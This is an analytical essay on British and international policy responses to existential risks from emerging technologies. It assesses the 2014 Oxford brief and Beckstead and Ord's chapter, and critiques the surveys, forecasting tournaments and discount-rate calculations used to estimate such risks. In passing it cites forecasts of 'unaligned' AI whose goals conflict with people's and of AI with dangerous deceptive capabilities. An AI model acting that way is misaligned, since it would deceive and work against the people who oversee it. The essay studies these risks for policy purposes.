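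Governments that act early risk regulating the wrong thing. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this as a dilemma, because a technology is easiest to control before anybody knows what harm it will do. If governments had written nanotechnology rules in 2000 to prevent grey goo, they might well have missed the fine particles that worried the academies four years later.

The authors concede much of this, writing that many of the risks are too unknown, and some too distant, for anyone to be confident in policies against a specific outcome. For now, they want governments to learn more and prepare their institutions to act quickly. This is a good defence of cheap, reversible measures such as research and monitoring, but a weaker one of compulsory insurance, which would burden laboratories at once.

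### 6. Governments should treat the risks as one class

The researchers argue that governments should address these risks together because officials can assess them in similar ways and sensible responses are often similar too. One advantage is that a single team could look for dangers in any field, including those no department is responsible for.

But the four technologies need different remedies. Vaccines help against an engineered virus but not against a country that sprays sulphates. Of the sixteen proposals in the brief's policy section, three apply only to biology, one applies only to AI, and none deals specifically with geoengineering or distributed manufacturing. Grouping the technologies together seems more useful for finding and comparing risks than for deciding what to do about each one.

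### The proposals

The authors describe their proposals as a starting point for experts to revise, and group them under three headings. Under "Learning More", a government or international agency could:

- pay scientists and engineers to report on possible dangers in their own fields, including the exact circumstances that would lead to harm
- include unprecedented technological risks in horizon scanning and risk registers, over suitable periods
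- commission an independent review like the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change

Under "Establishing safe governance and culture", it could:

- make new or reformed institutions accountable for the rights and needs of future generations
- encourage a safety culture like the nuclear industry's
- open a contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously, similar to an anti-terrorism hotline but also covering accidents
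- require institutes that do potentially dangerous research to insure against catastrophic accidents

Under "Longer term", it could:

- put one government body in charge of overseeing public funding for the riskiest research
- require researchers in particularly dangerous areas to register on a central database
- require companies that make DNA to order to screen the orders, check who their customers are and keep records
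- give developing countries safe technologies in exchange for setting up safety and monitoring systems
- forecast technological trends and disasters, partly through prediction markets, where people bet on future events
- fund vaccines, antivirals and antibiotics that scientists could quickly adapt to new diseases
- subsidise safe virtual environments for developing and testing AI
- develop early-warning systems for biological threats, particularly at ports
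- write national and international emergency plans for the most extreme scenarios, including the infection of key decision-makers

The executive summary also proposes that a member country ask the United Nations for guidance to make governments more open with each other about dangerous new technologies.

These ideas vary greatly in cost and difficulty. Adding an entry to a risk register costs very little. DNA screening was also practical, because the software was already on sale and a terrorist trying to build a virus might well need to order DNA from a company. But it would work only if companies everywhere took part, since a customer could otherwise order from a country without the rule. A register of researchers would have a similar weakness, because people working in secret would not sign up. It would help mainly if suppliers refused to sell to anyone not on it.

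Compulsory insurance is the least convincing proposal. Insurers usually set premiums from past losses, and the authors stress that these risks have no such record. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and after human extinction there would be nobody to make a claim. A government could set the premiums itself to discourage the most dangerous work, but it would need to know the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody does.

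### The chapter for the government's scientific adviser

*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) is the more official and the more cautious of the two documents. Beckstead and Ord wrote it for the first annual report of Sir Mark Walport, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. It appeared as a chapter in a volume of evidence, separate from the main report, *Innovation* (Walport and Craig, 2014). According to a notice in the evidence volume, its contributors came from outside government and their views "do not represent policy of any government or organisation". The chapter put the subject in an official document without committing ministers to any policy.

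Beckstead and Ord open with the benefits of technology. Over 150 years, average British income rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled to about 80. These gains are net of the accidents that new technologies caused, so the balance is overwhelmingly positive. They then introduce the possible exceptions, which are risks to large parts of the world or to human survival. The brief covers the benefits in a sentence or two before moving on to the dangers.

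The descriptions of the danger also differ. The brief acknowledges that its scenarios might seem "outlandish" but says experts widely recognise them as significant risks. Beckstead and Ord write that experts recognise them as potential low-probability, high-impact events, a category the civil service itself uses.

The researchers also argue that people now threaten human survival more than nature does. Humans have lived through about 200,000 years of natural hazards, so natural extinction in any one century must be unlikely. But nuclear weapons brought the world close to war within a few decades. The comparison is suggestive but uneven, because the natural record concerns the loss of the whole species, and many people might have survived a nuclear war.

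The chapter does not mention distributed manufacturing. On engineered disease, Beckstead and Ord rely on experiments, whereas the brief used Posner's story. In 2001 Australian researchers altered mousepox, which does not normally kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even among mice immune to the original virus. By 2003 another team had raised the rate to 100%, though it also found treatments that protected the mice.

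Beckstead and Ord cite the ferret experiments with H5N1 as evidence on transmissibility and give both sides of the dispute over them. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance. Critics replied that it would not help surveillance much because laboratories take too long to collect and sequence flu samples, and that mutations interact, so a change that is dangerous in one strain may not be in another. Experiments are better evidence than a story, but neither set of experiments produced a human disease that was both highly lethal and highly transmissible. Beckstead and Ord also accept that ordinary pandemics currently pose a greater threat than engineered ones, which the brief does not mention.

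"Unprecedented Technological Risks" notes that experts seriously disagree about AI. It cites a 2012 survey of leading AI researchers, many of whom thought the chance of an extremely bad outcome was far from negligible, but warns against taking the estimates at face value. AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in forecasting their effects on society, and fewer than a third of those asked replied.

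They compare this survey with the views of a panel of about 20 leading researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened in February 2009. The panel was sceptical that machines would rapidly improve beyond human control. It suggested that scientists explain to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely, but also called for more research on predicting and checking how complex systems behave.

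Beckstead and Ord object that the panel gave no reasons for its scepticism, included nobody who held the concerns it was assessing, and associated those concerns with science fiction. They add that Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, had since begun to discuss AI as a possible existential risk. Their objections are fair criticisms of how the panel worked, but they don't show that it was wrong. Beckstead and Ord conclude only that nobody could rule out a genuine risk. Many unlikely dangers would meet that low standard, but it is enough to support what they request here, further investigation and a place in the government's horizon scanning.

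A separate case study by the philosopher Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of the brief's seven authors, covers geoengineering. They explain why a country might find it hard to stop. If it sprayed sulphates for years and then suddenly stopped, the warming they had masked might return catastrophically fast. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also point out that once the technology exists, doing nothing is itself a decision with long-term consequences.

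Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh then identify a difference that weakens the case for treating all these risks alike. Governments can feasibly choose not to use geoengineering, such as spraying sulphates, and this may be the default. With other technologies, commercial and short-term benefits create strong pressure to go ahead, so governments have to look for ways to make development safer. Refusing biotechnology or AI altogether would mean giving up medicines and industries.

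Beckstead and Ord keep most of the brief's explanation of why markets and politics fail, but they ask for much less. They conclude by calling for horizon scanning, foresight programmes, risk assessment and research to guide policy. In the passage on disease, they also ask that intelligence agencies watch for misuse and that regulators adapt as the science changes. They do not ask for DNA screening, a register of researchers, a hotline or compulsory insurance. A government could accept their requests more easily, since Britain already had a horizon-scanning programme. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a government had acted on them than whether it had passed a law on DNA screening, because a department can say it has considered a risk without changing anything.

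### The response in 2014 and 2015

No published reply to the brief from a minister or government department is known. *Good policy ideas that won't happen (yet)* (Bowerman, 2014), by Niel Bowerman, a former climate scientist who co-wrote the brief, gives the fullest account of its reception. He claimed that the brief had circulated widely through several departments and that senior civil servants, advisers and politicians had read it, but he named none of them and described no decision that followed. He was writing on 14 September, the month the brief came out, so he could not have known about any later effects.

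The rest of Bowerman's account is easier to believe because it mostly describes failure. Over the previous year, he and his colleagues at the Centre for Effective Altruism had held more than a dozen meetings with British policymakers and devised hundreds of possible policies, on subjects from poverty to extinction. Bowerman reports that policymakers dismissed the overwhelming majority without investigating them further. They rejected more funding for research on global catastrophic risks because of the cost, and disaster shelters because the idea was "too weird". Proposals had the best chance if they required little or nothing from politicians.

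Two larger ideas failed because experts disagreed. One was an international panel on biotechnological risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Stephen Stedman, a former senior UN official, had asked more than fifty experts about it, found no prominent scientist willing to lead it, and returned the rest of his funding. Bowerman thought incentives were part of the problem, because climate scientists who raised the alarm kept their freedom and attracted more research money, while biologists who did the same would invite restrictions on their own work.

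The other idea was a parliamentary inquiry into unprecedented technological risk. It was attractive because the government has to respond in writing to a select committee's report, but not to a university's brief. However, committees mostly gather witnesses' views, and Bowerman admitted that even researchers inside the Future of Humanity Institute disagreed about what to do, so his group decided that an inquiry would be premature.

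The House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee was holding a related inquiry into how well the civil service prepared for long-term challenges. Nobody mentions the brief or existential risk in the transcript of its December hearing, *Oral evidence* (2014). Jon Day, who helped run the government's horizon scanning programme, told MPs that long-term work inevitably had to "battle with the current agenda" for the attention of ministers and senior officials. The programme's first four studies were on big data, competition for natural resources, young people's social attitudes and population change in emerging economies.

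Campbell McCafferty, the official in charge of emergency planning, described a different way to prepare for surprises. His staff planned for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties, so local services could respond to events that were not in the risk assessment. This avoids having to predict a new danger, and it probably works well for an unfamiliar emergency of ordinary size. But a plan for thousands of casualties would not help much against a disease that infected most of the country, including the people meant to carry it out.

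The MP Paul Flynn raised the problem of false alarms. He complained that officials had planned to spend £1 billion on swine flu in 2009 after a forecast of about 65,000 British deaths, when by his count fewer than 150 people had died of it. Sally Davies, the Chief Medical Officer, replied that the early Mexican figures had missed many infections, which made the virus look deadlier than it was. Anyone who asks for precautions against rare events will face Flynn's complaint, because most of them look wasteful afterwards. The brief notes that the benefits of successful safety measures are largely invisible, but it doesn't suggest how a minister could defend the spending.

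The committee reported in March 2015. In its announcement, UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash* (2015), the MPs criticised the Cabinet Office's five-person horizon-scanning team as too small, noting that Canada's equivalent had about 25 staff. They shared the brief's view that immediate business crowds out preparation for the unexpected, but their main example was another financial crisis, and they wanted the government to do more to promote new technology. Other work from Oxford did influence the report. The Oxford Martin School's *Leadership for the long term* (2015) notes that the MPs drew on *Now for the Long Term*, a 2013 report by a commission of global leaders, and on a book by the school's director, Ian Goldin.

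Academics also took up the subject independently of the brief. Kira Matus, a public policy scholar at the London School of Economics, wrote *Existential risk* in the winter of 2014, after a workshop there in June. She agreed that the subject deserved special attention but doubted that ordinary regulation could cope with it. She argued that calculations would be highly speculative and that people would demand to know whether something was absolutely safe, which no regulator can promise. She also expected public attention to shift between threats with the news. That would be a problem for the brief's proposals, which need steady support for decades.

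The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos, came closest to matching the brief's concerns. CSER welcomed the forum's 2015 *Global Risks Report* for its attention to AI, synthetic biology and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. The forum warned that laboratories could not fully assess the risks of such technologies in advance and that some might be existential. It also wanted scientists and regulators to agree on rules for gene drives before anyone released one, much as the brief had argued for acting early. CSER does not claim that the brief influenced the forum, and the similarity is weak evidence that it did. Bostrom had also published *Superintelligence*, a widely discussed book on the dangers of AI, in 2014, and the forum's passage on AI drew directly on Russell.

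## Can a catastrophe without precedent be given a probability and a price?

Beckstead and Ord's 2014 chapter contains one probability that rests on a long record. Beckstead and Ord asked how likely humans would have been to last this long if nature were very dangerous. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction in each century had been 1 in 500, the chance of surviving them all would have been:

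(1 − 1/500)^2,000 ≈ 1.8%

*Homo erectus*, which they call our closest ancestor, lasted about 18,000 centuries. For a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, the same calculation gives:

(1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 ≈ 2.7%

They give "less than 2%" for both results, which is slightly wrong for the second. The error hardly matters, because a risk of 1 in 4,600 would bring the figure down to 2%.

The 1.8% is the chance that our species would have survived this long if the risk were 1 in 500. Because that chance is so low, a risk that high is hard to believe. The figure is not the probability of natural extinction, or the probability that the risk exceeds 1 in 500. The second bound is weaker than it looks because it relies on the record of another species, which died out. Beckstead and Ord add that the median mammal species lasts about 2.2 million years. At a constant rate, that would mean a risk of about 1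 in 32,000 per century.

Only survivors can make this argument, so it is open to the objection that Tegmark and Bostrom raised about the Brookhaven collider. If a thousand planets each had a 2% chance of surviving 2,000 centuries, about twenty would survive, and historians on all twenty would find an unbroken record of survival, however dangerous their planets had been. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for this tendency of people to find too few disasters in the part of the past on which their own existence depended.

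Researchers can partly answer the objection by using evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as the Moon's craters, which record asteroid impacts, and the extinction rates of other mammals. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated that the annual chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They thought survivorship bias was unlikely to change those bounds much.

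None of this carries over to new technologies, because the calculation assumes that the dangers have stayed the same throughout, and nobody could engineer a virus in the first 1,999 centuries. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing extinction, which by the same 2% standard rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 4.7%. A risk of that size would make extinction within a century almost certain. There is no such record for a technology that nobody has built yet.

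Beckstead and Ord instead cite a near miss, the Cuban missile crisis. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of a nuclear war during the crisis between one in three and even, and they doubt that humanity could survive hundreds of centuries like that. His estimate is a good reason to worry, but it is a poor basis for a calculation because it is one man's recollection and concerns war, not extinction.

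### Asking the experts

With no record of such catastrophes to draw on, researchers have mostly asked people to guess how likely they are. In their 2014 brief, the Future of Humanity Institute researchers and their co-authors wrote that participants at a 2008 Oxford conference put the chance of a technologically induced global catastrophe in the next century above ten percent. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reports the results of the informal questionnaire behind this claim, but doesn't include that figure. It gives a separate median for each cause, and a median of 19% for human extinction from all causes before 2100.

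The claim is still a fair inference. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 13%. The same method gives about 31% for disasters that kill at least a billion people. Medians don't strictly combine in this way, but "greater than ten percent" looks like a cautious summary of what these people believed.

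The respondents' beliefs are weak evidence about the world. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They gave no sample size and left out blank answers, though some blanks may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. Asking about causes one at a time can also raise the total, because each named cause brings a vivid story to mind. The answers on nanotechnology are another reason for caution, since respondents thought nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to end humanity, four years after the British academies' sceptical report on self-replicating machines.

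The 2012 survey of AI researchers had a more clearly defined sample. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited researchers in the field when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and 29 replied. According to Beckstead and Ord, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The respondents gave a 20% chance that the effects on humanity would be "extremely good", 40% that they would be good on balance, 19% neutral, 13% bad on balance, and 8% "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The brief gives 7% for the last figure.

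Beckstead and Ord describe these five figures as medians too, but they add up to exactly 100%, which medians, unlike averages, usually don't. If they are averages, and the 71 researchers who never replied all thought the chance of existential catastrophe was zero, the average for all 100 researchers would be 2.3%. Beckstead and Ord also point out that predictions about AI have a mixed record, and that a researcher's degree of confidence does not measure an objective chance.

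Ord later gave his own estimates in *Three lines of defence*, evidence to the House of Lords that also proposed new government posts. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at "very roughly" one in six, and broke it down with figures from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In that breakdown, "unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with people's.

| Cause | Chance within 100 years |
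|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
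| **All causes** | **1 in 6** |

If the causes are independent, they combine to about 18%, which is close enough to one in six for figures this coarse. AI accounts for more than half of the total. More than a quarter comes from "unforeseen" and "other" risks, for which the table names no mechanism. An official could reasonably ask how anyone arrives at 1 in 30 for dangers that nobody has thought of, but leaving them out would amount to estimating their risk at zero, which is harder to defend given that nobody in 1930 foresaw the hydrogen bomb.

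Ord calls the figures "rough personal estimates" and says other experts will differ, but he told the Lords that these risks are not low in probability. In 2014 he and Beckstead had put similar risks in the civil service's low-probability, high-impact category. An official who read both documents would have had to decide whether one in six counts as low probability.

### Making forecasters compete

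The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried to improve on questionnaires. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Later, experts and superforecasters debated each other. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

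The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with specialists putting the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

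Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If the disagreement had come from missing information, it should have narrowed as people shared what they knew. It seems to have come from deeper assumptions, such as how much weight to give a detailed argument for disaster when earlier predictions of disaster have failed.

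Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been those who took the subject most seriously.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a companion survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of very unlikely events. Experts who have thought about the subject for years are probably harder to sway, but the organisers did not run the same test on them. Karger, the institute's research director, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters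 and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

A tournament also can't pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly. The organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. That may show better judgement, but a participant can predict the others' forecasts accurately even if all those forecasts are wrong.

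In September 2025, when it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute published a first check on accuracy, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

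These results weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters over the experts on AI, since people who expect slow progress will naturally expect little danger. But the experts did poorly as well, and an AI that solves olympiad problems sooner than expected isn't necessarily more dangerous. Both groups had also been too optimistic about green technology. Over all 38 questions they were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Most importantly for officials, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on extinction, so it doesn't yet show whose forecasts to believe on questions that can't be checked.

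Some analysts use the tournament's forecasts anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether the dangers of scientific progress could outweigh its benefits, treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, while acknowledging that the forecasts may be wrong. Using them is reasonable if the analyst runs the calculation with each group's figures, because the difference between the two can change the conclusion.

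The largest recent exercise covers only AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Of these specialists, 214 completed all three rounds. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the brief's seven authors, is also among the study's many co-authors.

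The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over five years and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyber attacks. These are averages across the panel, so a few very high estimates can raise them, whereas the tournament's figures are medians.

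The numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's mainly because their threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower. An event qualifies if it causes any one of more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or grave damage to things that have no price, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina caused losses of about $125 billion in 2005. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that forecasts for harm on that scale by 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. A minister who heard "20% by 2030" from one adviser and "0.35% by 2030" from another might think the advisers disagreed, when both could be right.

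The 18 risks also can't be added together. The researchers expect the outcomes to be related and did not estimate a combined chance. If the outcomes were independent, a 10% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, so as few as 34 people judged some of them, and people often think their own field is especially dangerous. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, a fifth completed the survey.

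Unlike the earlier surveys, the panel estimated how much precautions might help. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from about 22% to 12%. The estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%. The researchers did not ask what any of the measures would cost. They also left the measures undefined, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

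### Putting a price on it

The brief's authors turned their 10% into money in a few lines. They took the value of everything the world produces in a year as $70 trillion, assumed it would never grow, and used a discount rate of 3%. A fixed yearly sum that continues for ever is worth that sum divided by the discount rate:

$70 trillion ÷ 0.03 ≈ $2,300 trillion

A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is 0.1% a year. They assumed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total value, which makes the expected loss:

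$2,300 trillion × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ $230 billion a year

They gave this as "at least $200 billion". Everything depends on the inputs, as a few substitutions show.

| Discount rate | Value of all future output | Yearly price at a 10% risk per century | Yearly price at a 1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7,000 trillion | $700 billion | $70 billion |
| 3% | $2,300 trillion | $230 billion | $23 billion |
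| 7% | $1,000 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |

The highest price is seventy times the lowest, and serious people have defended every rate and probability in the table.

The brief presents its assumption of no growth as cautious, but that assumption is hard to reconcile with a 3% discount rate. In the Treasury's formula, 2 percentage points of the 3.5% rate reflect the expectation that people will be richer in future. Without that growth, the rate should be 1.5%, which raises the yearly price to about $470 billion. Including growth gives the same result, because output then rises by 2% a year while discounting reduces its value by 3.5%, leaving a net rate of about 1.5%. On the Treasury's assumptions, a consistent version of the brief's calculation gives about twice the published figure.

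A more serious limitation is that $230 billion is the value of removing the whole risk for a year, which no policy could do. A law on DNA screening that cut the total risk by a hundredth would be worth $2.3 billion a year to the world, and about $90 million to Britain, which produces some 4% of world output. If the risk is 1% per century, Britain's share falls to about $9 million. Such a law might still be worth its cost, but the $230 billion figure isn't enough to show that. It would also take an estimate of how much the law would reduce the risk, which the brief doesn't give for any of its proposals.

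Richard Posner, whose smallpox scenario the brief quotes, had tried a similar calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure equal to $100,000 for each person then alive. If the collider at Brookhaven had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of destroying the Earth, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, enough to affect whether the machine was worth running. At the physicists' own upper limit of 2 in a billion, the expected loss would be at most $1.2 million, which is trivial compared with the running costs.

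Posner also suggested working backwards from spending to risk. If a government spends $6 million a year to prevent a loss of $600 trillion, it is acting as if the spending removes a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million. Ministers can then ask their scientists whether the danger is that small. This test is useful because it shows the judgement implied by the budget, and because people often find it easier to say whether a number is absurdly low than to supply the right one.

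### People who do not exist yet

World output is a poor measure of what extinction would destroy. The brief quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted as long as a typical successful species. On that view, extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills 99% of people, because the survivors could still have descendants.

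Discounting gives almost no weight to nearly all of those people. At 3%, one life today counts as much as 2.6 million lives in 500 years' time. The economist Frank Ramsey, who devised the theory behind the Treasury's formula, wrote in 1928 that it was ethically indefensible to value enjoyments less merely because they come later. The Treasury's argument that future people will be richer is a better reason to discount money, but being richer doesn't make a person's life worth less. For this reason, the Treasury's 2022 *Green Book*, its manual for judging public spending, used only 1.5% for effects on health and life. Even at that rate, one life today counts as much as about 1,700 lives in 500 years' time.

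Other philosophers reject Sagan's calculation because they hold that a person who never exists has lost nothing, so extinction is terrible only for those who die. A government can't avoid taking sides on this, because a discount rate of zero and one of 3% both imply an answer. But it can check whether it would make the same decision under either view.

Counting future people in full has the awkward consequence that a tiny chance of preventing extinction can outweigh a certainty of saving many lives now. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving Sagan's 500 trillion lives has an expected gain of 500,000 lives, so a scheme with that chance of success would beat a vaccine programme certain to save 100,000 children. Almost anyone can claim such a chance for their scheme, and no auditor could refute it. Philosophers call the extreme version "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet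 and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance they are telling the truth seems to justify handing it over.

Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is the simplest way to avoid the problem, but it causes difficulties too. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas later showed that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unwelcome implications. The first is that it can be better to give up any certain benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. The second is that it can be better to turn down an enormous possible gain than to accept a tiny increase in risk. The third is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

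Those who want action reasonably reply that the probabilities involved aren't tiny. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction this century is higher than many risks that governments already spend money on. But this reply addresses only the size of the danger. A particular grant or regulation might reduce that danger by one part in a billion, in which case the objection to relying on tiny probabilities still applies in full.

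### When the average has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related difficulty in 2009 while studying climate change. The total expected loss depends on how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a 1% chance, and each loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely. The expected losses are $10 billion, $1 billion, $100 million and so on, which add up to about $11 billion. If each loss ten times larger is only ten times less likely, every step adds another $10 billion, so the total has no limit. Statisticians say the second pattern has a "fat tail".

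Weitzman argued that ignorance itself creates fat tails. People who estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a limited record may get it wrong, and allowing for that error raises the probability they should give to extreme outcomes. He also made the usual assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that society should give up almost anything today to secure a little more in the worst futures. He called this result the "dismal theorem", but he didn't recommend unlimited spending. He concluded that how much to spend depends on how bad the worst case can get, which economists know very little about, so they should be modest about their cost-benefit results.

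William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The infinite result disappears if the tail is thinner or the loss from extinction is finite. He also thought the assumption about poverty conflicted with how people behave. Taken literally, it implies that society should pay unlimited sums to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, but no society spends that way to prevent asteroid impacts.

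Nordhaus was right that no government should accept an infinite price. But capping the loss still leaves people to argue over how high the cap should be, as Weitzman had said. This problem is probably worse for a technology without precedent than for the climate, because geologists can at least study what happened when the Earth was hotter.

### Counting only the living

In their 2023 paper "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that governments should spend far more on prevention than they do, even if they count only their own living citizens and apply the methods they already use for road safety. This more modest argument avoids a problem with appeals to trillions of future people, which would also justify extreme sacrifices today that voters would never accept.

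The reasoning is easy to reproduce with round numbers. American agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million or more, a figure they derive largely from the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs. There are about 330 million Americans. A policy that cut the chance of all of them dying by one in a thousand would therefore be worth:

330 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.3 trillion

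The estimate does not depend on future generations, infinite losses or one-in-a-billion chances. It comes to $10,000 for each American. That per-person figure is a useful check, because many families would refuse to pay that much for a reduction in risk they could never observe. Yet even reducing the risk by one in 100,000 would be worth $33 billion.

This seems the best of the economic arguments for a government to use, since officials can accept it without adopting new ethical beliefs. It still requires an estimate of how much a given policy would reduce the risk, which every calculation here has lacked. It also doesn't justify some projects favored by people who prioritize the long-term future. A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through a global catastrophe might save the species, but it would do almost nothing for the average taxpayer. For projects like that, Shulman and Thornley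 appeal to citizens' willingness to pay something for the sake of later generations.

### The official rules in 2026

Under the Treasury's February 2026 guidance, the brief's calculation would give about $220 billion a year. The 1.5% discount rate that Freeman and Groom propose for social insurance would raise the figure to about $470 billion. In his evidence to the Lords, Ord had also asked for a change to the discount rate.

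The Treasury's allowance for catastrophe, 1% a year, covers much more than human extinction. If every such catastrophe ended humanity, the chance of extinction within a century would be 63%. The 2006 Stern Review did allow specifically for extinction in its discount rate, at 0.1% a year. That amounts to a 9.5% risk over a century, close to the figure in the brief, though Stern's team chose it as an assumption, not a forecast. The *Green Book* gives officials no standard value for preventing extinction.

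In the United States, the equivalent rules are in Circular A-4, the federal guidance on comparing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version used discount rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced them with a main rate of 2%, which would value preventing the brief's catastrophe at $350 billion a year. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke the new version and restore the old one, whose rates give a value between $100 billion and $230 billion, at least a third lower.

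Under the 2003 text, an agency may add a calculation at a lower discount rate if a regulation has important effects on later generations. The text normally requires a formal analysis of probabilities for regulations with effects above $1 billion a year. Where scientific uncertainty is too great for this, the agency may describe several possible outcomes without estimating how likely each one is.

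## Which ways of putting the case do officials take seriously?

Researchers have no agreed probability or cost to give officials, so they have relied heavily on wording. Since 2014 they have presented much the same dangers as threats to future generations, gaps in national resilience, poor value for money and matters of national security. Their requests have changed less. The 2014 brief recommended that governments make DNA companies screen their orders, and a very differently worded report recommended the same thing seven years later.

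### Extinction and future generations

The 2014 brief refers openly to extinction and to the future generations who would never exist as a result. This wording states the brief's greatest concern, but it leaves out the smaller disasters that officials are much more likely to face, and it can make a proposal sound eccentric. Policymakers had already told Bowerman's group that disaster shelters were "too weird".

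Arguing from the interests of future generations is a gentler way to put the case. In a 2018 paper, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan examined how British policymaking could represent people who are not yet born. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes report that CSER claims credit for creating a parliamentary group on the subject and inspiring a campaign for a Future Generations Bill. Lord John Bird's bill proposed a commissioner for future generations. An MP can support this out of concern about climate change or public debt, without accepting any forecast about AI or viruses. The drawback is that catastrophe can be neglected, because a commissioner could do the job while spending a whole term on pensions and housing.

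In their guide for other academics, Rios Rojas and colleagues list framing proposals "in a palatable way" as a useful skill. For a workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention, they recommend drafting different versions of the report for different audiences.

### Extreme risks and resilience

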